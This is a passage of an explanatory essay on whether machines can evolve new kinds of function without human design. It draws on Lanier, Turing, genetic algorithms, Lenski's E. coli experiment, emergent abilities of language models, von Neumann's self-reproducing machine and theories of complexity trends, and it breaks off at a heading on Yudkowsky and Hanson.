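# Can machines evolve into something new in kind without human design?

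## What is the argument that machines cannot evolve into something new?

People have asked whether machines could evolve for about as long as electronic computers have existed. Darwinian evolution is the change that occurs in a population when its members differ, pass those differences on to their copies, and leave more or fewer copies because of them. This definition doesn't require cells or DNA, and since the 1950s computer scientists have written programs meant to satisfy it. The usual kind is the evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of candidate solutions to a problem and keeps the better ones.

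Many people doubt that anything of this sort could turn machines into something new. Spelled out, the doubt runs roughly like this:

1. Life became complex through heritable variation and natural selection.
2. The variation came from mutation and from recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes.
3. Computers have neither mutation nor recombination.
4. So growing complexity in machines will not change their kind unless people design the change.

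A change of kind here means something like a new function or a new way of inheriting, rather than more speed or memory. The conclusion follows from the three premises above only if mutation and recombination under selection are the only way new kinds can arise without a designer. If one of the premises is false, the conclusion could still be true for another reason.

The opposite intuition is that enough complexity produces more by itself. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave an early analogy for this. A neutron that enters a small atomic pile causes a disturbance that soon dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile. Turing suggested that most human minds resemble the small pile, because an idea that reaches them produces on average less than one idea in reply, while a few minds build a whole theory from it. He asked whether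 a machine could be "supercritical" in the same way, but did not claim to know. He classed the passage among "recitations tending to produce belief", which he distinguished from convincing arguments.

### The biology behind the premises

An organism carries its hereditary information in DNA, a long molecule that works like a text in four chemical letters. Genes are stretches of that text, and many of them specify proteins. A cell copies the whole text before it divides, very accurately but with occasional errors. Biologists call the inherited text the genotype, and the body and behaviour that develop from it the phenotype. Selection acts on the phenotype, as when a hawk catches a slow rabbit, but the genotype is passed to the next generation. If slow rabbits leave fewer young, and part of their slowness is heritable, the genes that contribute to it become rarer without any foresight.

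New variants arise in several ways. A point mutation swaps one DNA letter for another. Sometimes the copying machinery duplicates a stretch containing a whole gene. One copy can then keep doing the old job while the other accumulates changes and occasionally takes on a new one. The human genes for the eye's red-sensitive and green-sensitive pigments came from such a duplication. Recombination mixes existing variants without creating new letters. When a parent makes an egg or sperm cell, the two chromosomes of each pair exchange segments, and the child receives a mixture from both parents. Two useful mutations that arose in different animals can therefore end up in one descendant, without either having to arise again in the other's line.

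The premises leave out random drift, which biologists would add. In *A biological perspective on evolutionary computation* (2021), the computer scientists Miikkulainen and Forrest list four key drivers of evolution: natural selection, mutation, recombination and random drift. Drift is a change by chance alone in how common a gene variant is. The omission does not defeat the argument, but it hints that a computer might have mutation and recombination and still lack something.

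### Lanier's version of the doubt

The fullest statement of the sceptical case comes from Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) attacked six beliefs that he ascribed to many of his friends and colleagues and called "cybernetic totalism". Two of them matter here. One is that Darwin's process, or something like it, is the best description of all creativity and culture. The other is that Moore's Law, the doubling of computing power for a given cost about every 18 months, will improve the quality of information systems as well as the quantity. Together, these beliefs imply that machines will become clever as they become fast. Lanier thought that nobody knew how to write intelligent software, and that people had given up trying to understand the problem in favour of a "hope for software that evolves itself", which he called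 intellectual laziness.

Lanier does not hold the third premise of the numbered argument, so he is not defending that argument. He accepts that natural evolution was enough to produce people, and says he is not a creationist. Nor does he claim that computers lack mutation. Researchers had by then spent more than a decade on Darwinian methods of generating software, and Lanier enjoyed taking part. But he wrote that "while I love Darwin, I won't count on him to write code." He found some of the results fascinating and impressive but isolated, and thought nothing had come of the work that would make software in general better.

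That verdict describes the field as it stood in 2000, and later results could overturn it. Two of his other arguments, if they are right, would hold even if results improved. He writes that evolution is brilliant at optimising and stupid at strategising. A population that improves by small steps can reach a point where every small step makes it worse, and it stays there even if something much better lies further off. His example is the wheel, which evolution never produced, although it produced feet, claws, fins and paws.

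The other argument is that the parts of a system that change quickly may be unable to change very much. Living and digital systems both build up in layers, some slow to change and some quick, and Lanier knows of no case in which the quick layers can change a great deal. Germs adapt quickly to a new drug but would need a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer in 2000 could quickly write a new applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like everybody else's. Lanier says only that this "might be an inherent trade-off". He gives examples but no derivation, so a single clear case of a quick layer that changed a great deal would count heavily against it.

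His example for hardware is a laptop he had owned ten years earlier, with a program that indexed his files in about an hour. His new laptop was far faster in every respect, but the job took all night. One reason is that for many tasks the work more than doubles when the amount of data doubles. Another is that disks had grown faster than the connections to them. He adds that software is brittle, meaning that it breaks before it bends. These points answer people who treat Moore's Law as an argument, because they show that faster machines do not automatically bring better software. They do not prove that faster machines cannot bring it, and he concedes that speech recognition and translation had improved.

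At the end of the essay, Lanier reaches a conclusion close to the numbered one. He imagines the world full of microscopic robots and sees three likely outcomes. The robots run old software, or they evolve at nature's pace and so do little for millions of years, or they do new things soon but depend on people. Humans stay in control in all three. Lanier leaves out the disputed case, in which robots evolve much faster than nature without human help, because he believes that evolution has always been very slow, apart from special cases such as resistance to antibiotics.

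Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and one of the essay's main targets, answered that point directly in *One Half of an Argument* (2001). He argued that an evolutionary process inherently speeds up "because each stage introduces more powerful methods for creating the next stage". By his account, the first steps of life took billions of years, the main body plans tens of millions, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* hundreds of thousands, and technology then continued the same process even faster. This is the most developed version of the opposite intuition, but it depends on counting the body plans of animals and the World Wide Web as stages of one process. On the wheel, he pointed out that wheel-like structures exist at the scale of proteins, that wheels are of little use without roads, and that evolution produced a species that makes both.

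Yet Kurzweil conceded to Lanier that nobody could set up a huge evolutionary algorithm and wait for human-level intelligence to come out, because the process would get stuck. He proposed instead that researchers work out how the brain produces intelligence and copy its methods, some of which organise themselves. His plan therefore still involved a good deal of human design.

George Dyson, a historian of technology, gave a wilder reply, which McCarty (2000) passed on to a mailing list for humanities scholars in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*. Lanier had complained about bad software, but Dyson argued that "it is lousy code that is bringing the digital universe to life". He saw faulty instructions and leftover subroutines as a primordial soup that might produce the kind of tolerance for error found in molecular biology. But he offered no mechanism by which a crashing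 program would leave more copies than a sound one, and without such a mechanism his account includes errors but no selection.

### Turing's proposals and the basic algorithm

Turing had thought of using evolution as a method long before this, in a 1948 report published only after his death. He named a "genetical or evolutionary search" alongside intellectual and cultural searches. Langdon, who keeps a bibliography of the field that developed later, quotes Turing's description of a search in which "a combination of genes is looked for, the criterion being survival value".

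Turing made a fuller proposal in his 1950 paper. He wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and he guessed that it would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write the whole program, even if they threw nothing away. So he suggested that programmers write a much simpler "child machine" and then educate it. They would not get the child machine right the first time, so they would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. He compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes to the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection.

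Turing expected this to go faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a mutation to fix it. He also thought that when a problem has many satisfactory solutions, trying possibilities at random is probably better than going through them in order, because an ordered search may have to get through a very long run of possibilities that don't work.

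Several people built such systems over the next two decades, mostly independently. *An Introduction to Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1996) traces the history. In the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg used a scheme with one parent and one mutated offspring to tune the shapes of devices such as airfoils. Lawrence Fogel and two colleagues also relied on mutation alone. John Holland, at the University of Michigan, used a whole population and crossover, the usual name for recombination in computing, and called the result a genetic algorithm.

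The simplest genetic algorithm fits on half a page, and Mitchell (1995) sets out the steps in *Genetic Algorithms*. In a small example, the candidates are four strings of eight bits each, and the fitness function, the rule the experimenter uses to score them, counts the 1s in each string. The best possible score is 8. This problem is trivial, but the procedure is the same for a circuit layout or a factory schedule, with a harder scoring rule.

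| String | Bits | Score | Chance of selection at each draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11011010 | 5 | 5 in 12 |
| B | 00100001 | 2 | 2 in 12 |
| C | 00010111 | 4 | 4 in 12 |
| D | 01000000 | 1 | 1 in 12 |

The scores add up to 12, so the average is 3. The program now draws pairs of parents at random. Each string's chance of being drawn is proportional to its score, and the same string may be drawn more than once. Suppose the program draws A with C, and then A with B. String D then leaves no offspring.

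Each pair then undergoes crossover with a probability that the experimenter sets. In this example, A and C cross after the fifth position. One child takes the first five bits of A and the last three of C, giving 11011111, which scores 7. The other takes the remaining bits, giving 00010010, which scores 2. The second pair does not cross, so its children start out as copies of A and B.

Last, the program flips each bit in the children with a small probability. At Mitchell's example rate of one in a thousand, a flip would occur in a population of 32 bits in only about one generation in thirty, but suppose one occurs now, in the fourth position of the copy of B. It changes 00100001 to 00110001 and raises the score from 2 to 3. The new population's scores are 7, 2, 5 and 3, so the average has risen from 3 to 4.25 and the best score from 5 to 7. The program discards the old strings, scores the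 new ones and repeats the process, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

Crossover and mutation do different jobs even in this toy example. The string that scores 7 lacks only a 1 in the third position. Of the four original strings, only B had a 1 there, and B scored poorly. If the draw had passed over B, crossover among the survivors could not have restored that 1, and a mutation would have been needed.

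So the third premise is false as stated, because a programmer can give a computer both mutation and recombination in a few lines of code. A sceptic can concede this and still defend the conclusion by arguing that flipping bits and swapping the ends of strings are too weak to do what mutation and recombination do in nature. That claim is much harder to settle. Miikkulainen and Forrest, who think well of evolutionary algorithms, grant part of it. They find that the programs use small populations and very strong selection, and that they have not produced any major transition, meaning a change in what reproduces as a unit, like the one from single cells to many-celled bodies. They also find that most of the programs pass almost directly from genotype to phenotype. The eight-bit strings are an extreme case because they never grow into anything, and the score is a count of the inherited bits themselves.

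## What would count as a change in kind?

The sceptical argument ends with a claim about kinds, so it matters how large a change must be to count as a change in kind. Examples are everywhere if it's enough for a machine to do something no earlier machine did, but there are probably none if the change must be as large as the origin of animals. Researchers have proposed several definitions precise enough to apply to particular cases, though they sometimes lead to different answers.

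In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) start from the idea that a thing is new only relative to a description of what was there before. They call this description a model, and the concepts used to write it a meta-model. Suppose a biologist describes an island by listing three species of finch, with the population and average beak length of each. The list is the model, and concepts such as "species" and "length" belong to the meta-model.

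Novelty then comes in three classes. Variation gives a new value to something already in the model, such as a longer beak. Innovation changes the model but needs no new concepts, as when a fourth species appears on the island or a duplication adds a gene to a genome. Emergence changes the concepts themselves. The first many-celled bodies are an example, because a description in terms of single cells alone can't include them. Another is the arrival of sexual recombination, a new source of variation.

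Whether a change counts as variation or innovation depends on the model, as Banzhaf and colleagues accept. When a finch species dies out, its extinction is variation if the biologist keeps the species on the list with a population of zero, but innovation if the biologist removes it. This is awkward for anyone who wants novelty to be a plain fact about nature, but it makes people write down what they took the old system to be before they argue about whether the new one differs. Some numerical measures of novelty have a related weakness. In *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) concede that their measure, as they apply it, fixes the variables in advance and so cannot by itself capture a change in them.

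Banzhaf and colleagues count each new level of organisation as emergence only the first time it appears, because from then on the concept is in the meta-model. This part of their scheme is harder to accept. Taylor, in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2019), would judge every novelty against the description that applied when the system started, because each such event opens up new possibilities, not just the first one. His rule also suits an argument about machines better, since an observer who kept updating the description could make anything look ordinary after the fact.

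The evolutionary biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed a much narrower idea in 1995, the major transition. In Banzhaf and colleagues' version, entities that could replicate on their own become parts of a larger entity and can then replicate only as part of it. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, lists the standard cases: genes joined into chromosomes, ancient microbes merged to form the cell with a nucleus, single cells formed bodies, and some animals formed societies like those of ants. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also counted changes in how information passes from one generation to the next, such as the origin of the genetic code and of human language.

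A third definition comes from the study of creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) describes a style of thinking as a space whose rules determine what a person can produce in it. People can explore the space by finding new things the rules already allow, or transform it by altering or dropping a rule, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. In Boden's example, chemists who assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not conceive of benzene as a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped that assumption, which led to a whole branch of chemistry.

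Boden admits that no clear-cut line separates the two, because even a trivial change of rule makes possible something that was impossible before. Somebody has to judge whether the rule was fundamental. *The transformational creativity hypothesis* examines how her spaces could be made precise enough for an experiment to prove her wrong. Boden also points out that evolution made its major changes of bodily form through many small steps, few if any of which would count as transformations by themselves. So a change in kind need not happen at a particular moment.

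### A longer beak and a new food

The table applies the three definitions to four cases. Banzhaf and colleagues classify the beak, gene duplication and the many-celled body. The other entries come from applying the definitions unchanged.

| Case | Variation, innovation or emergence? | Major transition? | Exploring or transforming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finch with a longer beak | Variation | No | Exploring |
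| Bacteria that start to use citrate in oxygen | Innovation | No | Probably transforming |
| Single cells that become a many-celled body | Emergence | Yes | Transforming |
| A larger language model that starts to solve a task | In dispute | No | In dispute |

The beak is easy to classify as a change in degree as long as the bird keeps eating the same seeds. If it grows long enough to reach a food that no ancestor could eat, a change in one quantity has produced a new way of living, and the case starts to resemble that of the bacteria.

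The bacteria belong to an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve initially identical populations of *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. They live in flasks with a little glucose, which they eat, and a lot of citrate, which they could not at first use for growth when oxygen was present. Microbiologists treat that inability as a defining trait of the species. For more than 30,000 generations, no population overcame it. *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that citrate users had appeared in one population by generation 31,500, and that the population grew several times larger.

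The change might have needed one extraordinarily rare mutation, or an ordinary mutation that worked only in cells already carrying certain earlier ones. The team had frozen samples throughout the experiment, so it could restart evolution from different dates. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that no citrate users turned up among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, nor among 9 trillion cells grown from 60 early samples. Later samples produced them significantly more often. Something in the population's history had therefore raised the odds, which favours the second explanation.

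The team then sequenced the genomes and, in *Genomic Analysis of a Key Innovation in an Experimental E. coli Population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012), traced the new ability to a duplication. *E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but normally switches it on only when oxygen is absent. The duplication put a copy of that gene next to DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, found that the earliest form of citrate use was weak and only slightly beneficial, and that further mutations improved it. They attribute the long wait partly to competition, since a slight advantage is easily lost while rivals are still gaining larger ones.

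Feeding on citrate looks like a change in kind, because no adjustment to the ancestor's rate of growth on glucose describes it, and the descendants went on to diversify around the new food. A sceptic can fairly reply that the ancestor could already make the transporter and that its descendants only began to make it under new conditions. This is probably the best-documented novelty that anyone has watched evolve, but the strictest definition, that of a major transition, excludes it because a bacterium with an extra gene copy is still one bacterium that divides in two. Rainey makes the general point that duplicated genes remain parts of the same evolutionary individual.

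The experiment also shows that a new trait can take a long time to appear. Anyone who had stopped it at generation 30,000 would have concluded that these bacteria could not evolve the trait, and after thirty years eleven of the twelve populations still had not evolved it. A computer experiment that produces nothing new in a few thousand generations is therefore weak evidence that nothing new could evolve.

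### When cells become a body

All three definitions agree about many-celled bodies, but deciding when a group of cells has become a body takes some care. Cells that stick together after dividing form a clump, which Banzhaf and colleagues would call an aggregate. It becomes a higher-level entity when the organisation of the whole constrains what its members do. In Rainey's Darwinian terms, the groups themselves must vary, reproduce and pass on their differences. Selection can then favour a group whose members do things that would be ruinous for a cell living alone, such as giving up reproduction to become skin.

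Rainey distinguishes two routes to a new individual. Relatives can combine, as the cells of an animal do, but they need a life cycle that lets the group reproduce as a whole. Unrelated partners can also combine, as microbes did in forming the cell with a nucleus, but they need some way of aligning their reproductive interests. Growing larger solves neither problem, so a bigger clump of cells that can't reproduce as a clump is no closer to being an animal.

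He also describes a change in the opposite direction. A few cancers, including one that afflicts Tasmanian devils, now spread from one host to another, mutating and undergoing selection as separate lineages. Cells that were once part of a body have become an evolving population, though no higher level has appeared.

### Language models that suddenly succeed

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers scale it up by giving it more adjustable numbers, more text and more computing time. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models are scaled up. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates their definition, under which an ability is emergent if models perform at random up to a certain scale and well above random beyond it. Multi-step reasoning is one example, and *Emergence* (2025)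 counts 137 on Wei and colleagues' list. Calling an ability "emergent" in this sense means that a score rises suddenly, which is a much weaker claim than the word makes in Banzhaf's scheme.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023, in a passage that *Emergence* quotes, that the jumps appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric". This can happen on tasks with many steps. If a single mistake spoils the answer to a 20-step task, and mistakes at different steps are independent, then a model that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

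| Accuracy at each step | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1.2% |
| 0.85 | 17 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 12.2% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 35.8% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 81.8% |

As the model's success rate per step rises from 0.80 to 0.95, it gets three more steps in twenty right on average, but its success rate on the whole task rises about thirtyfold. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 1.2% chance of completing each task would more likely than not score zero on 50 of them, and so appear to have no ability at all. Schaeffer and his co-authors found that many reported jumps disappeared when they used continuous scores or better statistics.

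Later work suggests that some jumps remain under continuous scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports a study by Du and colleagues that ranked models by pre-training loss, which is how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. Abilities appeared once the loss fell to a certain threshold, and the threshold remained when the scores were continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt shifts that occur together in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. All-or-nothing scoring is unlikely to explain those shifts, but a change in a small model's vocabulary is quite different from a new ability in a large model.

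Researchers usually train one model at each size, because training is expensive. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) used toy models and partly reset language models to compare training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. On some tasks, performance jumped suddenly with scale for certain seeds and rose steadily for others. On this account the jumps are real, since a given model either has a concept or lacks it, but there is no fixed size at which the concept appears, and greater size only changes the odds that a model has it. Similarly, in Lenski's experiment, one of twelve populations that started out identical evolved the ability to feed on citrate.

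The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer score shows it growing smoothly. A 36% success rate is very different from a 1% rate for someone who wants the task done. But the smooth cases look like variation rather than a change in kind, because anyone who knew the accuracy per step could have predicted the success rate. Jumps that remain under finer scoring are stronger candidates, though a sharp threshold alone does not show that the model works in a new way. A genuine jump would support the idea behind Turing's atomic pile, that enough of something behaves differently from a little of it. It would be little evidence about evolution, because scaling does not involve a population of models that copy themselves.

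### Three working tests

No single definition fits all these cases, so it is more useful to ask three separate questions about any system that might have changed in kind.

One test is whether the system has a new function. It must do something useful that its ancestors could not do, and that cannot be expressed just by changing the quantities in a description of those ancestors. Following Taylor, the observer should choose that description before the run begins. The citrate users pass this test. The longer beak fails if the diet stays the same. A language model passes only if its jump in performance still appears under a finer score and involves more than getting better at the same steps.

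One test is whether there is a new unit of selection. Something that did not previously leave copies of itself must begin to do so, with inherited differences that affect how many copies it leaves. Animals passed this test when groups of cells began to reproduce as groups. The contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils also passes, although it is not a major transition, so the test is broader than that idea.

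One test is whether a change introduces a new way of generating or inheriting variation. Sexual recombination and the genetic code both pass. Lenski's citrate-using bacteria fail, because bacteria were duplicating stretches of their DNA long before his experiment. The biologist Conrad Waddington had something close to this test in mind in 1969, in a passage that Taylor quotes. He thought it was not enough for mutations to insert new parameters into existing programmes, and wrote that "they must actually be able to rewrite the programmes."

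The eight-bit strings of the simple genetic algorithm fail all three tests. Their scores rise, but the description already included every string they could become, and the programmer supplied both the copying and the crossover. If the programmer had started with mutation alone and added crossover halfway through, the program would have gained a new way of generating variation and passed the third test, but only because the programmer designed the change. The sceptic's conclusion allows for designed changes, so a counterexample must pass at least one of the tests, and the change must come from something other than the programmer.

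## Does complexity lead to more complexity in evolution?

Early life consisted of single cells, and life now includes animals as complex as elephants. People who think that complexity produces more complexity by itself often have this history in mind, but it can support several different claims. The maximum complexity of living things may have risen over time, or the average may have. A much stronger claim is that complexity causes further complexity, so that complex lineages are more likely than simple ones to become more complex. Only this last claim resembles Turing's atomic pile, and it could be false even if the maximum and the average have both risen.

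In *Evolution and Complexity*, Miconi (2008) uses "functional complexity" only for systems whose parts interact to produce some result. It rises with the number of parts and the differences between them. A pile of rubble takes longer to describe than a brick wall because its pieces differ more, but it lacks functional complexity because the pieces do nothing together. Miconi knew of no serious author who denied that maximum functional complexity had risen over the history of life, but biologists disagree about why.

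### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Ordinary machines seem to build only things simpler than themselves. A car factory, for example, is more complicated than a car. If each machine in a line built the next, the machines should therefore become simpler until one could build nothing. Animals have evidently avoided this decline. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed this difference between machines and animals in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. As Rocha (2025) explains in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for a threshold of complexity above which machines could reproduce and possibly become more complex. Copying alone did not interest him much, because a growing crystal also repeats its own pattern without becoming more complex.

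His design has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it describes, and a copier, which duplicates a description without reading it. A controller runs the two in the right order. The machine also carries a description of all three parts. To reproduce, the machine copies the description, builds a new constructor, copier and controller from one copy, and gives the offspring another copy.

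The machine has to both follow the description as instructions and copy it, because the description cannot contain a full account of itself. That account would need to include an account of the account, and so on without end. Copying the description without interpreting it avoids the problem. Cells do much the same with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy before they divide. Von Neumann gave his lectures four years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

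Suppose the machine also contains a device that does a job unrelated to reproduction, and an error changes the part of the description that covers this device. The machine then builds offspring with the altered device and gives them the altered description, so their offspring inherit the change too. If only the device itself is damaged, the offspring don't inherit the damage. The altered device may be more complex than the original, and then the machine has built something more complex than itself.

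McMullin argues in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity* that von Neumann's real problem was how machines could build more complex ones in a general and open-ended way, although many readers took his design to be a demonstration that machines can copy themselves. Solving this problem requires a class of machines that spans a wide range of complexity, with mutations linking the whole class. McMullin adds that every machine in the class should be able to reproduce. Von Neumann's design meets these requirements because the extra device can be anything the constructor can build, and the rest of the machine keeps reproducing regardless of what the device is.

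So a machine can, in principle, build a machine more complex than itself. But McMullin calls self-reproduction "necessary (not sufficient)" for Darwinian selection, and a network of possible mutations doesn't determine which way a population will move through it. A machine with a more complex device may leave fewer copies than its rivals, for instance because it takes longer to build. Mutations can generally also turn complex machines back into simple ones.

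Von Neumann worked out his constructor in detail on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states. Rocha grants that this version and its successors are brittle, but blames the computer languages rather than the theory, and thinks redundancy in the code would help, as it does in the genetic code.

### Growth without a push

The maximum level of complexity can rise even if neither mutation nor selection favours complexity. The biologist Daniel McShea calls a trend "driven" if a consistent bias pushes lineages in one direction throughout the range they occupy. A "passive" trend has no such overall bias. Lineages spread in both directions but cannot go below a lower limit, such as the minimum an organism needs to stay alive. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that life's increase in complexity was passive.

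In a simple model, every lineage starts at the minimum level of complexity and, at each step, moves up or down one level with equal chance. A lineage that would drop below the minimum stays there.

| Steps taken | Average height above the floor | Share of lineages on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.5 | 8.0% |
| 400 | 15.5 | 4.0% |
| 1,600 | 31.4 | 2.0% |

After 100 steps, the average lineage is 7.5 levels above the floor, and about one in a hundred has reached level 26 or higher. The floor is still the most common level, both here and in the other rows. Someone who looked only at the highest lineages would see steady progress and might invent a cause for it. The average also grows more slowly over time, whereas a chain reaction would speed up. Doubling the average takes about four times as many steps.

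A driven trend leaves fewer lineages at the minimum level of complexity. If the chance of stepping up is 60% instead of 50%, the average after 100 steps is about 22, and only about one lineage in 500 is still at the minimum. So the simplest organisms are a better guide to the cause of the trend than the most complex ones. Gould pointed out that bacteria have always been the dominant form of life by any reasonable measure, and Miconi finds a similar pattern among more complex organisms. Arthropods, the group that includes insects, far outnumber vertebrates, and macaques thrive while many great apes are close to extinction.

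This is good evidence against a strong push towards complexity in all lineages, but not against a push in some. Miconi accepts that selection drove the growth of primate brains, because a large brain uses so much energy that it is unlikely to evolve for no reason. A trend can be passive overall even if selection acts strongly on every lineage, as long as it favours more complexity in some and less in others. *How evolution guides complexity* (Yaeger, 2009) found something similar when it measured the complexity of neural activity in artificial creatures in a simulated ecosystem. Evolution always guided the changes in complexity, but "not in a single direction".

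The calculation assumes that a lineage at level 26 has the same chance of rising as a lineage at level 1. That assumption is wrong if complexity leads to more complexity, and biologists have proposed several ways this could happen.

### How complexity could feed itself

The best-known mechanism is the arms race. Prey evolve a defence, predators evolve a way around it, and the prey then need a further defence. There are real cases. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that the size of the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, correlates in primates with the size of their social groups and not with diet or range, which suggests that living among clever companions favoured intelligence. But arms races lead to more complexity as a general rule only if complexity is needed to cope with complexity. Miconi argues that a simple opponent often does well by exploiting one weak point, and researchers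 who set computer programs to evolve against each other have repeatedly seen this.

Organisms also make new places for other organisms to live. Beetles bore into the wood of trees, and bacteria live in the guts of beetles. The biologist John Tyler Bonner argued that there is "always room at the top", because animals that grow larger escape predators and competitors, and large bodies need more division of labour among their cells. But Miconi notes that Bonner never considered the passive explanation and that his fossil data fit it well. A new place to live also does not always require a more complex organism, since an animal that lives inside another can more easily do without eyes or a stomach.

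Gene duplication provides a more direct kind of feedback. A genome with 2,000 genes has twice as many to duplicate as one with 1,000, and so twice as many spare copies that might take on new functions. If each gene had a fixed chance of producing a lasting duplicate, the number of genes would grow exponentially. However, each gene also has some chance of being lost, and larger genomes have more genes to lose. The number grows only if genes are gained faster than they are lost, which genome size alone does not determine.

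Dependencies between parts can also build up without being useful, a process biologists call constructive neutral evolution. Suppose a protein works by itself but happens to stick to a second protein, which stabilizes it. A mutation that would make the first protein unstable on its own now does no harm, because the second keeps it stable, so the mutation can spread by chance. The cell then needs both proteins to do what one did before. Only a few mutations would restore the first protein's independence, whereas many could deepen its dependence, so the dependence tends to grow rather than reverse.

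A likely example is a pump in the cells of fungi. It contains a ring built from three kinds of protein, while the same ring in animals has two. In 2012 Gregory Finnigan and colleagues reconstructed the ancestral proteins and found that the third kind came from a duplicated gene. Each copy then lost the ability to fit some of the positions that the original protein could fill. Fungi now need both copies, although the ring once worked with only two kinds of protein.

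In *Complexity by Subtraction*, McShea and Hordijk (2013) treat such cases as instances of a broader principle, which McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon call the zero-force evolutionary law. Parts that vary independently tend to become different from one another unless something prevents it. If complexity means only the number of different kinds of part, we should expect it to increase, and a lack of increase needs explaining. This expectation fits with a passive trend only if selection and other constraints remove complexity about as fast as it accumulates. McShea and Hordijk also accept that selection is needed to explain why a system with many parts does anything useful.

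### When selection removes parts

Selection often removes complexity. As dust mites evolved to be tiny, they lost much of their digestive system, including the stomach, and now have to eat the same piece of food several times. Some cavefish have lost their eyes. Parasites commonly become simpler because the host performs some of the functions they need to survive.

In 1967, Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues watched RNA evolve into a simpler form in a test tube. They took the RNA of a virus that infects bacteria and put it in a solution with raw materials and the enzyme that copies it. RNA is a chemical relative of DNA, and it carries this virus's genes. They repeatedly moved a small sample to a fresh tube after a short time, so molecules that copied quickly left the most descendants. By the 74th transfer, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length. In a cell, the virus needs genes for its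 coat and for infection, but in the tube those genes only slowed copying. The population had heredity, mutation and strong selection, but it became simpler because faster-copying molecules left more descendants and the solution supplied everything else they needed.

The skull shows a similar trend over a much longer time. Christian Sidor found that the number of different skull bones fell over 150 million years in the synapsids, the group that includes mammals and their extinct relatives. McShea and Hordijk stress that the average declined and the most complex skulls also disappeared. A passive trend would have left some of those complex skulls, so this looks like a driven trend towards simplicity, perhaps because a rigid skull is better for chewing. But the result depends on how complexity is measured. Another study, of four-limbed animals more widely, found that as the number of bones fell,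 the remaining ones became more closely connected.

McShea and Hordijk suspect that many complex organs evolved by gaining too many parts early on and then losing some. They compare this to making a stone arch by starting with a heap of stones and removing those that don't help to hold the arch up, which avoids the problem of explaining how half an arch could have stood.

In their other example, a genetic algorithm evolved rules for a simulated ring of 149 cells, each black or white. A cell could see only itself and three neighbours on each side, yet the whole ring had to turn black if most cells had started black, and white otherwise. The better rules formed patches of colour whose boundaries moved and collided, which carried information across the ring. In generation 16 of one run, one type of boundary was up to 11 cells wide and cycled through four patterns. By generation 63 it was one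 cell wide and had a single pattern. Simpler boundaries collided in less space, so they interfered less with their neighbours and the ring turned the correct colour more often. This shows that evolution can improve a system by simplifying it, but two computer tasks and one set of skulls are too few to establish how often this happens.

### When to expect an upward trend

Miconi gives three conditions for a sustained rise in maximum complexity. First, the designs that the system can generate must include useful ones of unlimited complexity. Second, the search must not limit how complex those designs can become. Von Neumann's machine goes a long way towards meeting these two conditions. Third, the current population must always have more possible steps to successful designs at least as complex as the present maximum than to designs that would cause the starting points of those steps to fail.

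Spiegelman's RNA fails the last condition. Almost any molecule that lost an unneeded gene copied itself faster, and these faster molecules drove out the longer ones from which something more complex might have developed. Miconi calls evolution a double-edged sword for complexity. It has a great advantage over random search when complex ancestors survive long enough to serve as stepping stones, because altering a working design is much more likely to produce another working design than assembling parts at random is. If those ancestors don't survive, evolution can do worse than random search, which would eventually find complex designs by chance.

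The condition can also start or stop holding as a population evolves. A simple, very efficient competitor could end a long rise in complexity, and one lucky mutation could bring many robust, complex designs within reach. Nobody can count all the possible steps open to a real population, so the condition is easier to apply after the fact than before. But it explains why adding mutation and selection to a computer is not enough to guarantee growth in complexity. Miconi observed that artificial evolution seemed strongly biased against continued growth, so the lack of such a bias in nature needed explaining.

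### Yudkowsky and Hanson on the history of life

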